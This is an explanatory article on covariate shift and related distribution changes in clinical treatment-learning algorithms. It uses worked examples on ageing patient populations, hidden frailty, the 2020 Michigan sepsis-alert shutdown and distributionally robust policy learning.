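# Covariate shift in patient populations: what happens to online treatment learners when incoming patients suddenly become older

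## Patient streams, treatment policies and learners that keep learning

A treatment policy is a rule that maps what staff know about a patient before treatment to a treatment. "Add a second drug if blood pressure stays low for six hours" is a treatment policy. A neural network can also be one, though it is harder to interpret. Most policies stay fixed until somebody revises them. An online learner is an algorithm that updates its own policy during use, based on the outcomes of successive patients. Fixed policies and online learners both depend on the patients they learned from, and hospitals do not choose which patients arrive. When the mix of patients changes but each kind of patient still responds to each treatment as before, statisticians call the change covariate shift. A sudden rise in patients' ages is one example.

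Suppose a hospital uses software to recommend a blood-pressure drug for people with severe infections. The software learned from several thousand past admissions, mostly of people between 45 and 60. In January, a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department just as influenza spreads through the local care homes, and within a week the ward is full of people in their seventies and eighties. The software still recommends a drug for each of them, though it has almost no data on anyone like them.

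Something similar happened at the University of Michigan Hospital in April 2020, when the hospital switched off a widely used Epic Systems program that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it had begun raising false alarms. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to changes in patient demographics that came with Covid-19. The parallel is imperfect because the program did not choose treatments, and because the pandemic also changed what a fever was likely to indicate, so the new mix of patients was only part of the problem. The hospital's response was the usual one, in which a committee turns the software off. An online learner might instead adjust by itself as the new patients' outcomes come in. Whether it adjusts fast enough, or in the right direction,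 depends on how such learners work.

### Covariates, treatments and outcomes

Covariates are facts that staff record about a patient before treatment, such as age, blood pressure and kidney function. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) uses a medical example to introduce the usual notation, in which X stands for the covariates, A for the treatment (the "action") and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. A treatment policy, written π, assigns each X either a treatment or a probability for each treatment.

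The value of a policy is the average outcome it produces in a population, so it can change when the population does. Suppose a policy leads to recovery in 90% of patients under 60 and 60% of patients over 75. On a ward where four in five patients are in the younger group and the rest are in the older one, 84% recover. If the proportions are reversed, 66% recover, although neither the policy nor anybody's response to treatment has changed. The drop doesn't prove the policy wrong, because 60% may be the best that anyone can do for the older group. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (Ganesaraman and Kosorok, 2026) analyses a method that looks for the policy with the highest value on a reference distribution of patients, which the designer must choose. If the designer chooses last year's patients, the policy will be tuned to them.

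### One decision or many

In the simplest setting, each patient needs one decision. The learner picks a treatment, observes the outcome, and moves on to a different patient. Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit. Each treatment is an arm, the outcome determines the reward, and the context (here the patient's covariates) affects which arm gives the best reward. The problem is hard because the learner observes the reward only for the arm it chose, as *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits* (Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) specifies in its definition. Choosing an antibiotic at admission fits this setting reasonably well.

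In septic shock, infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors start with the drug norepinephrine and then judge, hour by hour, whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) treated this as a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Each choice changes the patient's state, which affects later choices. The study divided each hospital stay into hourly steps, up to 120, and described each hour by 14 changing measurements and fixed characteristics such as age. The action was whether to start vasopressin. The hourly reward was a weighted combination of in-hospital death, blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, a marker of tissues short of oxygen.

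Reinforcement learning needs a way to credit a treatment for what happens later, and Q-values do that job. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from giving treatment a to a patient in state s and then treating that patient as well as possible from there on. The learner starts from arbitrary numbers and corrects them again and again:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the patient has moved to, and the maximum is over the treatments available in that state. If the reward for an hour is 2 and the best Q-value in the next state is 10, then with γ = 0.99 the new estimate is 11.9. *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning* applies the same formula to choosing blood-pressure drugs, with check-up results and smoking as the state.

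The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Kalimouttou and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward 24 hours away keeps 79% of its weight and one 120 hours away keeps 30%. They also reran the analysis with 0.90, at which a reward 24 hours away keeps 8%. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the problem becomes a contextual bandit.

The formula computes one estimate from another. If a state rarely occurs in the data, such as an 85-year-old in shock with failing kidneys, its Q-value on the right-hand side may be little better than a guess, and each update carries the error back to the states that lead to it.

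### One turn of an online learner

On the imaginary ward, a turn begins when a patient, say an 82-year-old woman, arrives and staff enter her covariates. The learner estimates her outcome under each drug and recommends one, which her doctor accepts or overrides. Her covariates, the drug she received and whether she recovered go into the store of past cases. At the next update, the learner re-estimates its model from that store and uses the revised policy for the patients who follow.

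Oralytics is a smartphone app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its use with 79 participants between September 2023 and July 2024. Each participant had a toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day for 70 days the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. Every morning the software fetched the latest brushing data, matched each reward to the state and action that preceded it, and made a new schedule of prompts. Every Sunday it re-estimated a single model from all participants' data to date. Pooling made sense because one person supplies only 140 decisions, too few to learn much from. Pooling also means that a newcomer starts with a policy shaped by other people's responses, whether or not the newcomer resembles them.

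If a ward filled with older people between one Sunday's update and the next, it would treat all of them under a policy set before they came. Ganesaraman and Kosorok call this sort of batch updating a tractable middle ground between learning once from old records and updating after every decision. They also point out that each batch of data comes from a policy that earlier patients' results helped to set, so the patients' records are not independent of one another, as textbook tests assume they are. They prove that the learned policy still approaches the best one as the number of patients grows. However, their proof assumes that every patient's starting state comes from one common distribution, and an influx of 80-year-olds breaks that assumption.

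Learning is slow because the feedback is partial and often late. If an 82-year-old recovers on drug A, nobody finds out what drug B would have done for her. Oralytics had its rewards the next morning, but the effects of blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, take much longer to measure. *Stroke Prevention With Oral Anticoagulants in High-Risk Atrial Fibrillation* (Okumura, Akao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the large trials. In one of them, 3.33% of patients aged 75 and over had a major bleed each year on the newer drug apixaban, against 5.19% on the older drug warfarin. That difference is substantial for patients, but if a learner put a hundred people on each drug, the expected gap after a year would be only about two bleeds. Designers get around the delay with quick signals that stand in for the outcome they care about, as Kalimouttou and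 colleagues did when they added hourly blood pressure and lactate to in-hospital death. The policy then depends on how well the quick signals track the slow outcome, which could differ between a 50-year-old and an 85-year-old.

### Exploration and regret

A learner gets feedback only on the treatments it gives, so if it always picks the one that currently looks best, it may never collect the data that would show another is better. Exploration means sometimes giving a treatment because its effect is uncertain, even though it may be worse for the present patient. Regret is the total benefit lost so far by not giving each patient the best treatment. If drug A would save 80% of patients over 75 and drug B 70%, a learner that gives B to forty of them has an expected regret of four lives. Nobody can calculate regret on a real ward, because that would require the outcomes of treatments that patients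 never received. In a simulation, the programmer sets the true effect of every treatment, which is one reason so much of the evidence on these learners comes from simulated patients.

An upper-confidence-bound algorithm explores by adding a margin for uncertainty to each treatment's estimated benefit and picking the treatment with the highest total. Given the same data and the same patient, it always makes the same choice. Thompson sampling randomly draws a benefit for each treatment from the values the data make plausible and picks the treatment with the highest draw, so a treatment with a small chance of being best gets a small share of the patients.

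Dimakopoulou and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with a deterministic upper-confidence-bound algorithm in a simulation that resembles the ward's situation. They gave each algorithm fifty starting cases from a small corner of a two-covariate space, then drew later cases from the whole space. One of the three treatments was the worst in that corner but the best for most later cases. Thompson sampling found the right assignment within 10,000 cases in 84% of simulations, compared with 51% for the upper-confidence-bound algorithm. The deterministic algorithm kept assigning whole regions to the same treatment, and its margin for uncertainty was too small to make it try the one it had underrated. When the model behind the algorithms was too simple for the true pattern of benefits, the success rates fell to 39% and 29%. The abstract covariates and synthetic rewards are very different from hospital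 data, and 10,000 cases is a lot for one ward. But a hospital can face the same failure, in which early data from one kind of patient produce confident and mistaken estimates for everyone else.

### Learning from records first

Few hospitals would let an untrained algorithm treat seriously ill people, so developers tend to begin with offline learning, which fits a policy to existing records in which doctors chose the treatments. Kalimouttou and colleagues used offline learning alone to derive the vasopressin rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, half of them between 56 and 70 years old. They then checked it against the records of 10,217 patients elsewhere, whose median age was 67. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, whereas their doctors started it in 31%. Patients whose doctors' choices matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds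 ratio 0.81). The rule did not guide any patient's treatment, so the comparison depends on adjusting for the reasons behind the doctors' choices, some of which are never recorded.

Offline learning can also be a first stage. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a system that first trains on 10,000 simulated patient histories, using a method that allows only treatments that clinicians in the data gave often enough to patients in a similar state. In use, the system compares the Q-values of five separately trained networks and asks an expert when they disagree too much. It keeps learning through small updates from two stores of past cases, called replay buffers. One has room for 10,000 cases labelled by experts, and the other for 50,000 cases that have only a model's predictions.

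A replay buffer keeps a learner from forgetting what it learned earlier, but this can also slow its adaptation to a sudden change. If the ward admits forty people a day, a week's intake makes up under 3% of a full buffer of 10,000 cases. Sampling evenly from the buffer would therefore retrain the learner almost entirely on the old population. Qin and colleagues instead favor recent cases, giving each a weight that decays exponentially with the time since it was recorded. Faster decay shifts training toward the new patients sooner, but it also phases out the younger ones sooner.

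Hardly any of this is used in routine care yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of systematic reviews from December 2025, covers eight reviews of software that supports treatment decisions, none of which documented routine, regulated use.

### Why age

Age is an unusually informative covariate. Hospitals have a date of birth for nearly everyone, unlike most measurements, and age affects both a patient's risk and their response to treatment. Okumura and colleagues explain that older patients with atrial fibrillation have more strokes and more bleeds, so the reasons for and against giving a blood thinner both grow stronger with age. Kidney function also declines. From about the age of 40, the kidneys' filtering rate falls by around 1 mL/min/1.73 m² a year, so a typical 80-year-old's rate is about 30 units lower than it was at 50. Drugs cleared by the kidneys then stay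 in the body longer and build up in the blood. Patients in the trials of these drugs were often younger than the people who now take them, so there is already an age mismatch without any influx of older patients.

Age also stands in for things that staff may not have recorded, mainly frailty, a general loss of physical reserve that makes any illness or drug more dangerous. Doctors have several frailty scales and don't agree on which is best. Alotaibi, Manktelow and colleagues (2026), in *The interaction between frailty and patient characteristics*, studied a teaching hospital in the English East Midlands that had introduced routine frailty scoring for everyone aged 65 and over in its emergency department, but 43.7% of such admissions with emergency data had no score. Among those with a score, median age rose from 74 in patients who were not frail to 84 in the severely frail, and the share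 who died in hospital rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. A learner given only age would therefore capture much of frailty's effect.

A policy that goes by age will treat many people as frailer or sturdier than they are, because a quarter of the patients who were not frail were 80 or older and a quarter of the severely frail were 77 or younger. Adding the frailty score to the covariates helps only where staff have recorded it, and the scores are not missing at random. Patients without a score were younger, with a median age of 76 against 80, and about half as likely to die in hospital.

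## What covariate shift is, and which other changes are mistaken for it

For every patient, the learner on the imaginary ward stores the covariates x, the treatment a and the outcome y. The probability of any such record splits into three factors:

p(x, a, y) = p(x) · p(a|x) · p(y|x, a)

Here p(x) is how common patients of type x are, p(a|x) is how often they get treatment a, and p(y|x, a) is how often those who get it have outcome y. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x, a) stays the same. Suppose people over 75 made up a tenth of admissions last month and make up two thirds this month, so p(x) has changed. If 72% of them recover on drug A in both months, p(y|x, a) has stayed the same for those patients on that drug.

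The definition allows p(a|x) to change, because it does so whenever doctors change their habits or the learner updates its policy. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, count a change in p(a|x) as covariate shift too, because a model of outcomes takes both x and a as inputs. They call it "policy shift" when only p(a|x) changes and "general covariate shift" when p(x) changes as well. Work on online learners usually uses the narrower sense, a change in the patients.

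If software ignores treatment and predicts y from x alone, a change in how clinicians treat patients can change its target, p(y|x), which is an average over whatever treatments patients get. Suppose 80% of a group recover with a drug and 50% without it. Then 65% recover when half of them get the drug, and 77% recover when 90% do. The old prediction is now wrong, even though nobody's response to the drug has changed. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite a real model of heart-disease risk whose predictions drifted away from actual rates in England, probably because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. A treatment learner with statin use in its records has some protection against this, since it estimates outcomes separately for people who take the drug and people who don't.

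### Concept shift and label shift

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x, a). For example, an antibiotic may cure fewer 60-year-olds than it did last year because local bacteria have become resistant. The cause can also be administrative. When the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately and the reported death rate fell, according to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite. To a learner trained on those records, every treatment for sepsis would suddenly have appeared to work better.

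Label shift is easiest to see in diagnosis. Suppose 80% of patients with bacterial sepsis have a fever and 10% of other patients do. On a ward where one patient in ten has sepsis, 47% of the feverish patients have it. If sepsis becomes three times as common, the figure rises to 77%, although fever is as common as before both in patients with sepsis and in those without it. In symbols, p(y) has changed while p(x|y) has stayed the same.

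Label shift fits treatment learning badly, because recovery comes after age and doesn't cause it. A change in the overall recovery rate is not evidence of label shift. The earlier fall from 84% to 66% was pure covariate shift, because it came entirely from reversing the proportions of young and old patients.

Several factors can also change at once. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, think such joint shifts are more common than not in medicine. They give a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones as an example of covariate shift. The example is reasonable, but real groups of older patients tend to differ in more than age.

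### Sudden, gradual and recurring shifts

None of these definitions mentions time. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, note that patient populations can change abruptly, gradually, in increments, or seasonally. A town's population ages by a few months each year. When a neighbouring emergency department closes, a ward's patient mix changes within days. Influenza brings in older people every winter, and most of them have gone by April.

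How sudden a shift is depends partly on the learner. An influx that takes five days is gradual for an algorithm that updates after every patient but sudden for one that updates once a week. When shifts recur, a learner that discards its winter policy in spring has to learn it again in December. In an early work on the subject, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat designed algorithms that keep a window of recent cases and store old rules in case the old conditions return. They found no window size that suits all situations, because a narrow window holds too few cases for a stable rule and a wide one slows the reaction to a change.

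Widmer and Kubat thought that rules change because concepts often depend on a hidden context, a variable that matters but is missing from the data. In their example, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. On a hospital ward, frailty can be such a variable.

### Frailty that nobody recorded

Suppose the influx comes from nursing homes, and the hospital records age but not frailty. These are invented recovery rates for patients over 75:

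| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Not frail | 80% | 70% |
| Frail | 40% | 60% |

The recovery rates for frail and non-frail patients on each drug stay the same. In the old population, 20% of the over-75s were frail, so 72% of the group would recover on drug A and 68% on drug B. Among the arrivals from nursing homes, 70% are frail, so 52% would recover on A and 63% on B. If the record includes frailty, this is a covariate shift, because the proportion of frail patients has risen but frail and non-frail patients each respond as before. If the record shows only that a patient is over 75, it is a concept shift, because p(y|x, a) for that group has changed, and the better drug for the group has switched from A to B.

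The algebra is short. If u stands for the hidden variable, then

p(y|x, a) = Σ p(y|x, u, a) · p(u|x, a), summing over the values of u

The influx changes only p(u|x, a), the share of frail people among patients whose records look alike. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) uses the same decomposition for predictions that don't involve a treatment.

The formula uses p(u|x, a) rather than p(u|x) because doctors can see unrecorded frailty and choose treatments based on it. Suppose that in the old population they gave drug A to 90% of the sturdy over-75s and to 10% of the frail ones. Patients on A were then mostly sturdy, and 79% recovered, while patients on B were mostly frail, and 63% recovered. If a learner instead assigns the drugs by recorded age alone, the recovery rates become 72% for A and 68% for B, even though the patients haven't changed. So when doctors act on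 unrecorded information, a change in who chooses the treatment can also appear as concept shift. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) studies bandits in this setting, where the reward depends on covariates that the algorithm never sees.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that when a hidden variable affects both the covariates and the outcome, a change in its distribution can produce covariate, label and concept shift all at once. In their simulation, y rose with x within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data showed y falling as x rose. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about the hidden one brought predictions closer to those of a model given all the variables. For the ward, the obvious variable to add is whether the patient came from a nursing home, which the admissions desk may well know even when nobody has scored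 frailty.

### A new disease

Suppose instead that the older patients bring a disease the hospital has never treated. The kind of shift depends on how staff record the disease. Covid-19 had no code in ICD-10, the international list of diagnoses, until April 2020, and Butler and colleagues note that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Patients recorded as having pneumonia therefore began to respond differently to treatment, which is concept shift. Patients given the new code had a covariate value that no earlier patient had.

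It is then unclear what "p(y|x, a) stays the same" means. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined where the new covariates fall outside the range of the old ones. The old population determines outcome probabilities only for the kinds of patients it contained. For any other patient, the old probability can take any value without contradicting the old data, so the difference between the old and new probabilities can too.

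People who call an influx of much older patients a covariate shift assume that an 85-year-old would have had some definite chance of recovery last year, even if none came in. For a familiar disease, that is a reasonable assumption about biology, but the hospital's old records can't be used to check it. The assumption doesn't apply to a new disease, which had no recovery rate last year because it didn't exist.

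Chen and Xia address this by pairing earlier patients with new ones so that the total distance between partners is small, then averaging the difference in outcomes within pairs. This gives a definite answer even when the two groups don't overlap, but the answer depends on which patients count as close. If the nearest match for an 85-year-old is a 65-year-old, the measure will show some concept shift simply because 85-year-olds fare worse, even if age affects the body just as it did before.

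### A replaced laboratory test

Doctors measure troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood, to diagnose heart attacks. Finlayson and colleagues describe how older versions of the test came back positive almost exclusively during heart attacks, while the newer high-sensitivity versions can be positive in a variety of conditions. When a hospital switches to a newer version, more patients test positive. In the covariate data, this looks like an influx of people with heart trouble, but the patients are the same, and a positive result is now weaker evidence of a heart attack.

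The usual correction for covariate shift, reweighting old records to resemble the new patients, is wrong when only the measurement has changed. Suppose a new kidney test reads 20% higher than the old one, so a patient who would have scored 100 now scores 120. Giving more weight to old records with scores of 120 would train the learner on people whose kidneys really were worse. Butler and colleagues open their article with an invented hospital that makes this error with its monitoring equipment, when it should have recalibrated the measurements. Running both tests on the same blood samples would reveal the problem in an afternoon.

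Sometimes the staff change their habits while the patients and instruments stay the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls a change in when and what clinicians record "clinical presence shift", and treats it as a mixture of covariate and concept shift in the observed data. Its effects could be large, since one analysis of hospital records cited by Finlayson and colleagues found that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time at which staff ordered the test was more useful for prediction than the result. If a ward under pressure starts ordering the same set of tests for everyone from a nursing home, an order no longer signals a doctor's worry.

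### The Michigan sepsis alert

The University of Michigan Hospital's sepsis program, which failed in 2020, was a prediction tool, not a treatment learner. Its failure can show what a shift looks like in a hospital, but not how an online learner would have coped. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the program off, attributes the failure to two changes. The change in demographics sounds like covariate shift, but the change in what a fever indicated does not. The letter gives no figures for either.

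Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the same program's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the program raised 953 alerts a day, or 9% of patients. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and the program raised 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%.

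Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing from the count. But even if none of the patients who left had raised an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would come to only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from changes in the patients who stayed.

The new patients may simply have been sicker, with a given score still implying the same chance of sepsis as before. Wong and colleagues say that cancelled operations and sicker patients could explain the higher proportion of alerts. Alternatively, the virus may have been producing the signs of bacterial sepsis in patients who did not have it. In the earlier example, if the share of patients with fever among those without bacterial sepsis rises from 10% to 40%, the chance that a feverish patient has bacterial sepsis falls from 47%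 to 18%. This is neither covariate shift nor label shift, because both p(y|x) and p(x|y) have changed. Wong and colleagues did not measure the program's accuracy, so their counts are compatible with both explanations.

The extra alarms may not all have been false. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied five Massachusetts hospitals and found sepsis caused by the coronavirus in 28.2% of admissions that tested positive for the virus. At the start of the pandemic, a third of those sepsis patients died. An alert for one of them was false only if the program was meant to detect only bacterial sepsis.

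The program also had problems that predate the pandemic. A check on Michigan's admissions from 2018 and 2019 found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* conflates this finding with the April 2020 shutdown, but admissions from those years can't show the effects of Covid-19. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the program's headline accuracy of 87% fell to 63% when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. Its scores seem to have depended on doctors' actions as much as on patients' condition. If so, doctors' test ordering in March 2020 may have raised scores by itself, though nobody has published data on that.

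Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that, across 227,091 hospital stays, the new version separated patients with sepsis from the rest fairly well, but it still raised many false alarms and its performance varied widely between institutions. A high number of false alarms is therefore not in itself evidence of a shift.

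Finding out what happened at Michigan would require individual records from before and after March 2020, with a consistent diagnosis for each patient. Researchers could then compare patients of the same age, temperature and blood pressure. If sepsis was as common among them in April as in January, the change was mainly covariate shift. Neither the letter nor the hospital counts include this comparison or the patients' ages.

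### Case-mix shift

Epidemiologists use the term "case mix" for the composition of the patients a clinic or hospital sees. A specialist centre, for example, has a different case mix from a family doctor's practice. Elayan and colleagues define case-mix shift as a change in p(x) with p(y|x) unchanged, which is also the definition of covariate shift.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, defines it as a change in the distribution of the cause. Age helps to determine survival, so for a model that predicts survival from age, case-mix shift means covariate shift. Pneumonia causes fever, so for a model that diagnoses pneumonia from temperature, it means label shift. The sepsis alert falls between the two, because age contributes to sepsis and fever results from it.

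A model is calibrated if about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk have the event. Its discrimination is how well it separates patients who will have the event from those who won't. Under van Amsterdam's definition, a perfectly calibrated survival model stays calibrated when the case mix shifts, but its discrimination may change, perhaps because a ward full of 80-year-olds is harder to rank by risk than a ward of mixed ages. A diagnostic model keeps its discrimination, but its calibration may change.

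In published re-tests of heart-disease models, van Amsterdam found that discrimination varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the 1,170 re-tests concerned diagnostic models, so there is little diagnostic data for the comparison.

A survival model can lose calibration after an influx of older patients even if p(y|x) has not changed. If the model always overestimated the survival of 85-year-olds but few of them were in its data, its overall calibration will look worse as soon as more arrive. A loss of calibration therefore indicates concept shift only if the model was right about older patients to begin with.

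### What the covariates can reveal

A hospital can tell from admission records, without outcome data, whether its patients have become older and whether some now fall outside the range the learner was trained on. It can also estimate how much more or less common each kind of patient has become. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, distinguish covariate shift from concept drift, a change in how outcomes depend on covariates, on this basis. A designer can estimate and correct covariate shift from the new patients' covariates, but can't identify concept drift that way, so the best they can do in advance is guard against the worst plausible case.

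Covariates can still hint at the cause. If kidney readings jump on the day the laboratory changes supplier, while ages and diagnoses stay the same, the test is more likely to have changed than the patients. But stable covariates are only weak evidence that nothing important has changed. On the imaginary ward, the share of frail people among the over-75s could rise from 20% to 70% while the number of over-75s stayed the same. Drug A would then go from the better choice to the worse one without any visible change in the recorded covariates.

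Only outcomes would reveal that change, and detecting it takes more patients for some drugs than for others. If old records have already established a 72% recovery rate on drug A, the standard calculation shows that about 40 new patients on it give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 52%. For drug B, where the rate falls from 68% to 63%, the same chance of detection requires about 700 patients.

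## When an older population changes the best treatment

Imagine that the ward's patients become older and nothing else about them changes. There is a short argument for leaving the treatment policy alone:

1. At every age, each treatment works as well as it did before.
2. The policy already chose the better treatment at every age.
3. The old population included people of all the ages now arriving, so there were data behind each of those choices.

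Therefore the policy still chooses the better treatment for every new patient.

The reasoning is sound, although the overall recovery rate may still fall. It requires data at every age because there is otherwise no reason to believe the policy was right at the ages without data. Any of the premises can fail in a real hospital, and an invented example is enough to show the harm from each failure.

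### Two drugs and a switch at 54

Put age on a scale x that runs from 0 at 18 years to 1 at 90, so that 54 is x = 0.5. Let the benefit of treatment B over treatment A, meaning the difference in a patient's chance of recovery, be

Δ(x) = 0.2 − 0.4x

A 25-year-old (x = 0.1) is 16 percentage points more likely to recover on drug B than on drug A. The drugs are equally good at 54, and by 83 (x = 0.9) a patient is 16 points more likely to recover on A. In the old population, ages are spread evenly from 25 to 61 (x = 0.1 to 0.6). In the new population, they are spread evenly from 47 to 83 (x = 0.4 to 0.9), so the average patient is 21.6 years older.

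In both populations, the best policy is to give B to patients below 54 and A to patients above 54. Only the share of patients over 54 has changed, from 20% to 80%.

Suppose the hospital has to choose one standard drug for everybody, or its software ignores age. Because Δ is a straight line, its average over a population equals its value at the average age. The average age has moved from x = 0.35, where B is better than A by 0.06, to x = 0.65, where B is worse by 0.06. The best single drug therefore changes from B to A, even though patients of any given age respond to both drugs as before. Epidemiologists call age an effect modifier here because the difference between the drugs depends on it. *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest* notes that if an effect modifier also influences who takes part in a trial, the trial's average effect does not represent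 the wider population.

If the hospital keeps giving B to everyone, its regret is small in the original population. B is the wrong drug for the fifth of patients who are over 54, and their chance of recovery is on average 0.02 lower than with the right drug, so the regret per patient is 0.004. In the new population, B is wrong for four fifths of patients, and their chance of recovery is on average 0.08 lower, so the regret per patient is 0.064. With forty admissions a day, the hospital would go from losing about one recovery a week to losing two or three a day.

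### If responses at each age change

The assumption that each treatment works as before at every age is stronger than necessary. Mo, Qi and Liu (2020) point out in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* that only the difference between the treatments has to stay the same. If overcrowding cuts the chance of recovery by ten percentage points on both drugs, Δ and the best policy don't change. Even if Δ changes, the best policy stays the same as long as the sign of Δ doesn't change at any age. An 80-year-old who does better on A should get A whether the margin is 14 points or 2.

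The loss is also small when the better drug changes for only a narrow range of ages. If B's benefit rises by 0.04 at every age, the switch should move from age 54 to 61. A hospital that keeps the old switch loses 0.004 per new patient, because the patients who get the wrong drug would do almost as well on either. Doubling the change would quadruple the loss, since more people would get the wrong drug and each would lose more. A rise of 0.2 would make B the better drug at every age up to 90, and the hospital would then lose 0.096 per patient by keeping the old switch.

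So the premise fails badly only when something reverses which treatment is better, either by a wide margin or for a large group. Unrecorded frailty did this in the nursing-home example, and bacteria that become resistant to one of two antibiotics could do the same.

### If the policy was already wrong for older patients

A policy can do almost perfectly in the original population and still be wrong for an entire age group. Giving B to everyone was wrong for all patients over 54, but it led to only four fewer recoveries per thousand patients. If recovery rates are near 50%, a comparison of the two drugs in patients over 54 would need nearly 10,000 of them on each drug for an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gap. The outcomes before the shift therefore gave the hospital very little reason to reconsider the policy.

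Policies can also be wrong at some ages because designers often search only a limited class of policies. Linear rules, for example, give the treatment when a weighted sum of the covariates is high enough. One of the most limited classes contains only policies that give every patient the same drug. Chen, Huling and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Sample Weighting to Facilitate Individualized Treatment Rule Learning*, list the reasons for limiting the class: logistics, law, ethics, politics, and the wish for a rule that clinicians can interpret.

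Whether the age mix matters depends on this restriction. Let d(x) be +1 where a policy gives B and −1 where it gives A, and let p(x) be the share of patients at age x. Then the amount by which the policy outperforms its exact opposite is

Σ p(x) · Δ(x) · d(x), summing over ages

The term for each age is largest when d(x) has the same sign as Δ(x). An unrestricted policy can match the sign at every age, and because p(x) is never negative, doing so is best for any age mix. A limited policy may be unable to match the sign everywhere. It then has to choose the worse treatment at some ages, and the best compromise depends on how many patients there are at each age.

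Only the sign of Δ matters for an unrestricted policy, but the best limited policy also depends on its size. Because p(x) and Δ(x) enter the sum only as a product, doubling the benefit for 70-year-olds has the same effect on a limited policy as doubling the number of 70-year-olds.

Mo and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using an example with two abstract covariates and a curved boundary between the patients who should get each treatment. They found the best linear rule for one population, then shifted the average of one covariate by about 1.5 standard deviations and the other by about 2. In the new population, the rule's advantage over random treatment was 94% smaller than that of the best linear rule for that population. The example is probably not typical, because the shift is large and a straight line fits the curved boundary poorly.

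Mo and colleagues also tried a more cautious linear rule, which maximises the worst result over all patient mixes within a set distance of the old one. It fell only 9% short in the new population, but 37% short in the old. It is hard to decide in advance how cautious the rule should be. Over a range of other shifts, the same cautious rule did between 85 points better and 37 points worse than the ordinary one. When they set the level of caution using 50 randomised patients from the new population, the worst result was less than 2 points behind the ordinary rule.

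Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, notes that a policy optimal for the original population can do arbitrarily badly after the covariates shift, and proposes a faster-learning method of guarding against the worst case. In experiments modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, the cautious policies improved on the standard method when the training and test counties differed, and were competitive with it when they didn't.

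An earlier version of the idea comes from cancer medicine. In *Robustifying Trial-Derived Treatment Rules to a Target Population*, Zhao (2017) observes that a flexible "black box" rule carries over to a new population without bias, but a linear rule may no longer be the best linear rule there unless the best possible rule is linear. Zhao first uses a flexible model to estimate which treatment is best for each trial patient, then looks for the linear rule with the best guaranteed performance over a range of populations whose averages and spreads resemble the trial's.

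Zhao applied this to 751 men with advanced prostate cancer who had received chemotherapy with or without a second drug, atrasentan. The rules used ten covariates, including age. Their estimated average survival times were 754 to 765 days, compared with 749 for a rule from a standard survival model. The standard errors were about 70 days, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates also came from the same trial, so they don't measure how well the rules would work for older men.

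### A good policy with the wrong forecast

If the limited class contains the best possible policy, the age mix no longer affects which policy to choose. Chen and colleagues make this point but add that designers can't know whether their class contains that policy. They recommend adjusting only partly for the new population, because full adjustment can make the estimates unstable.

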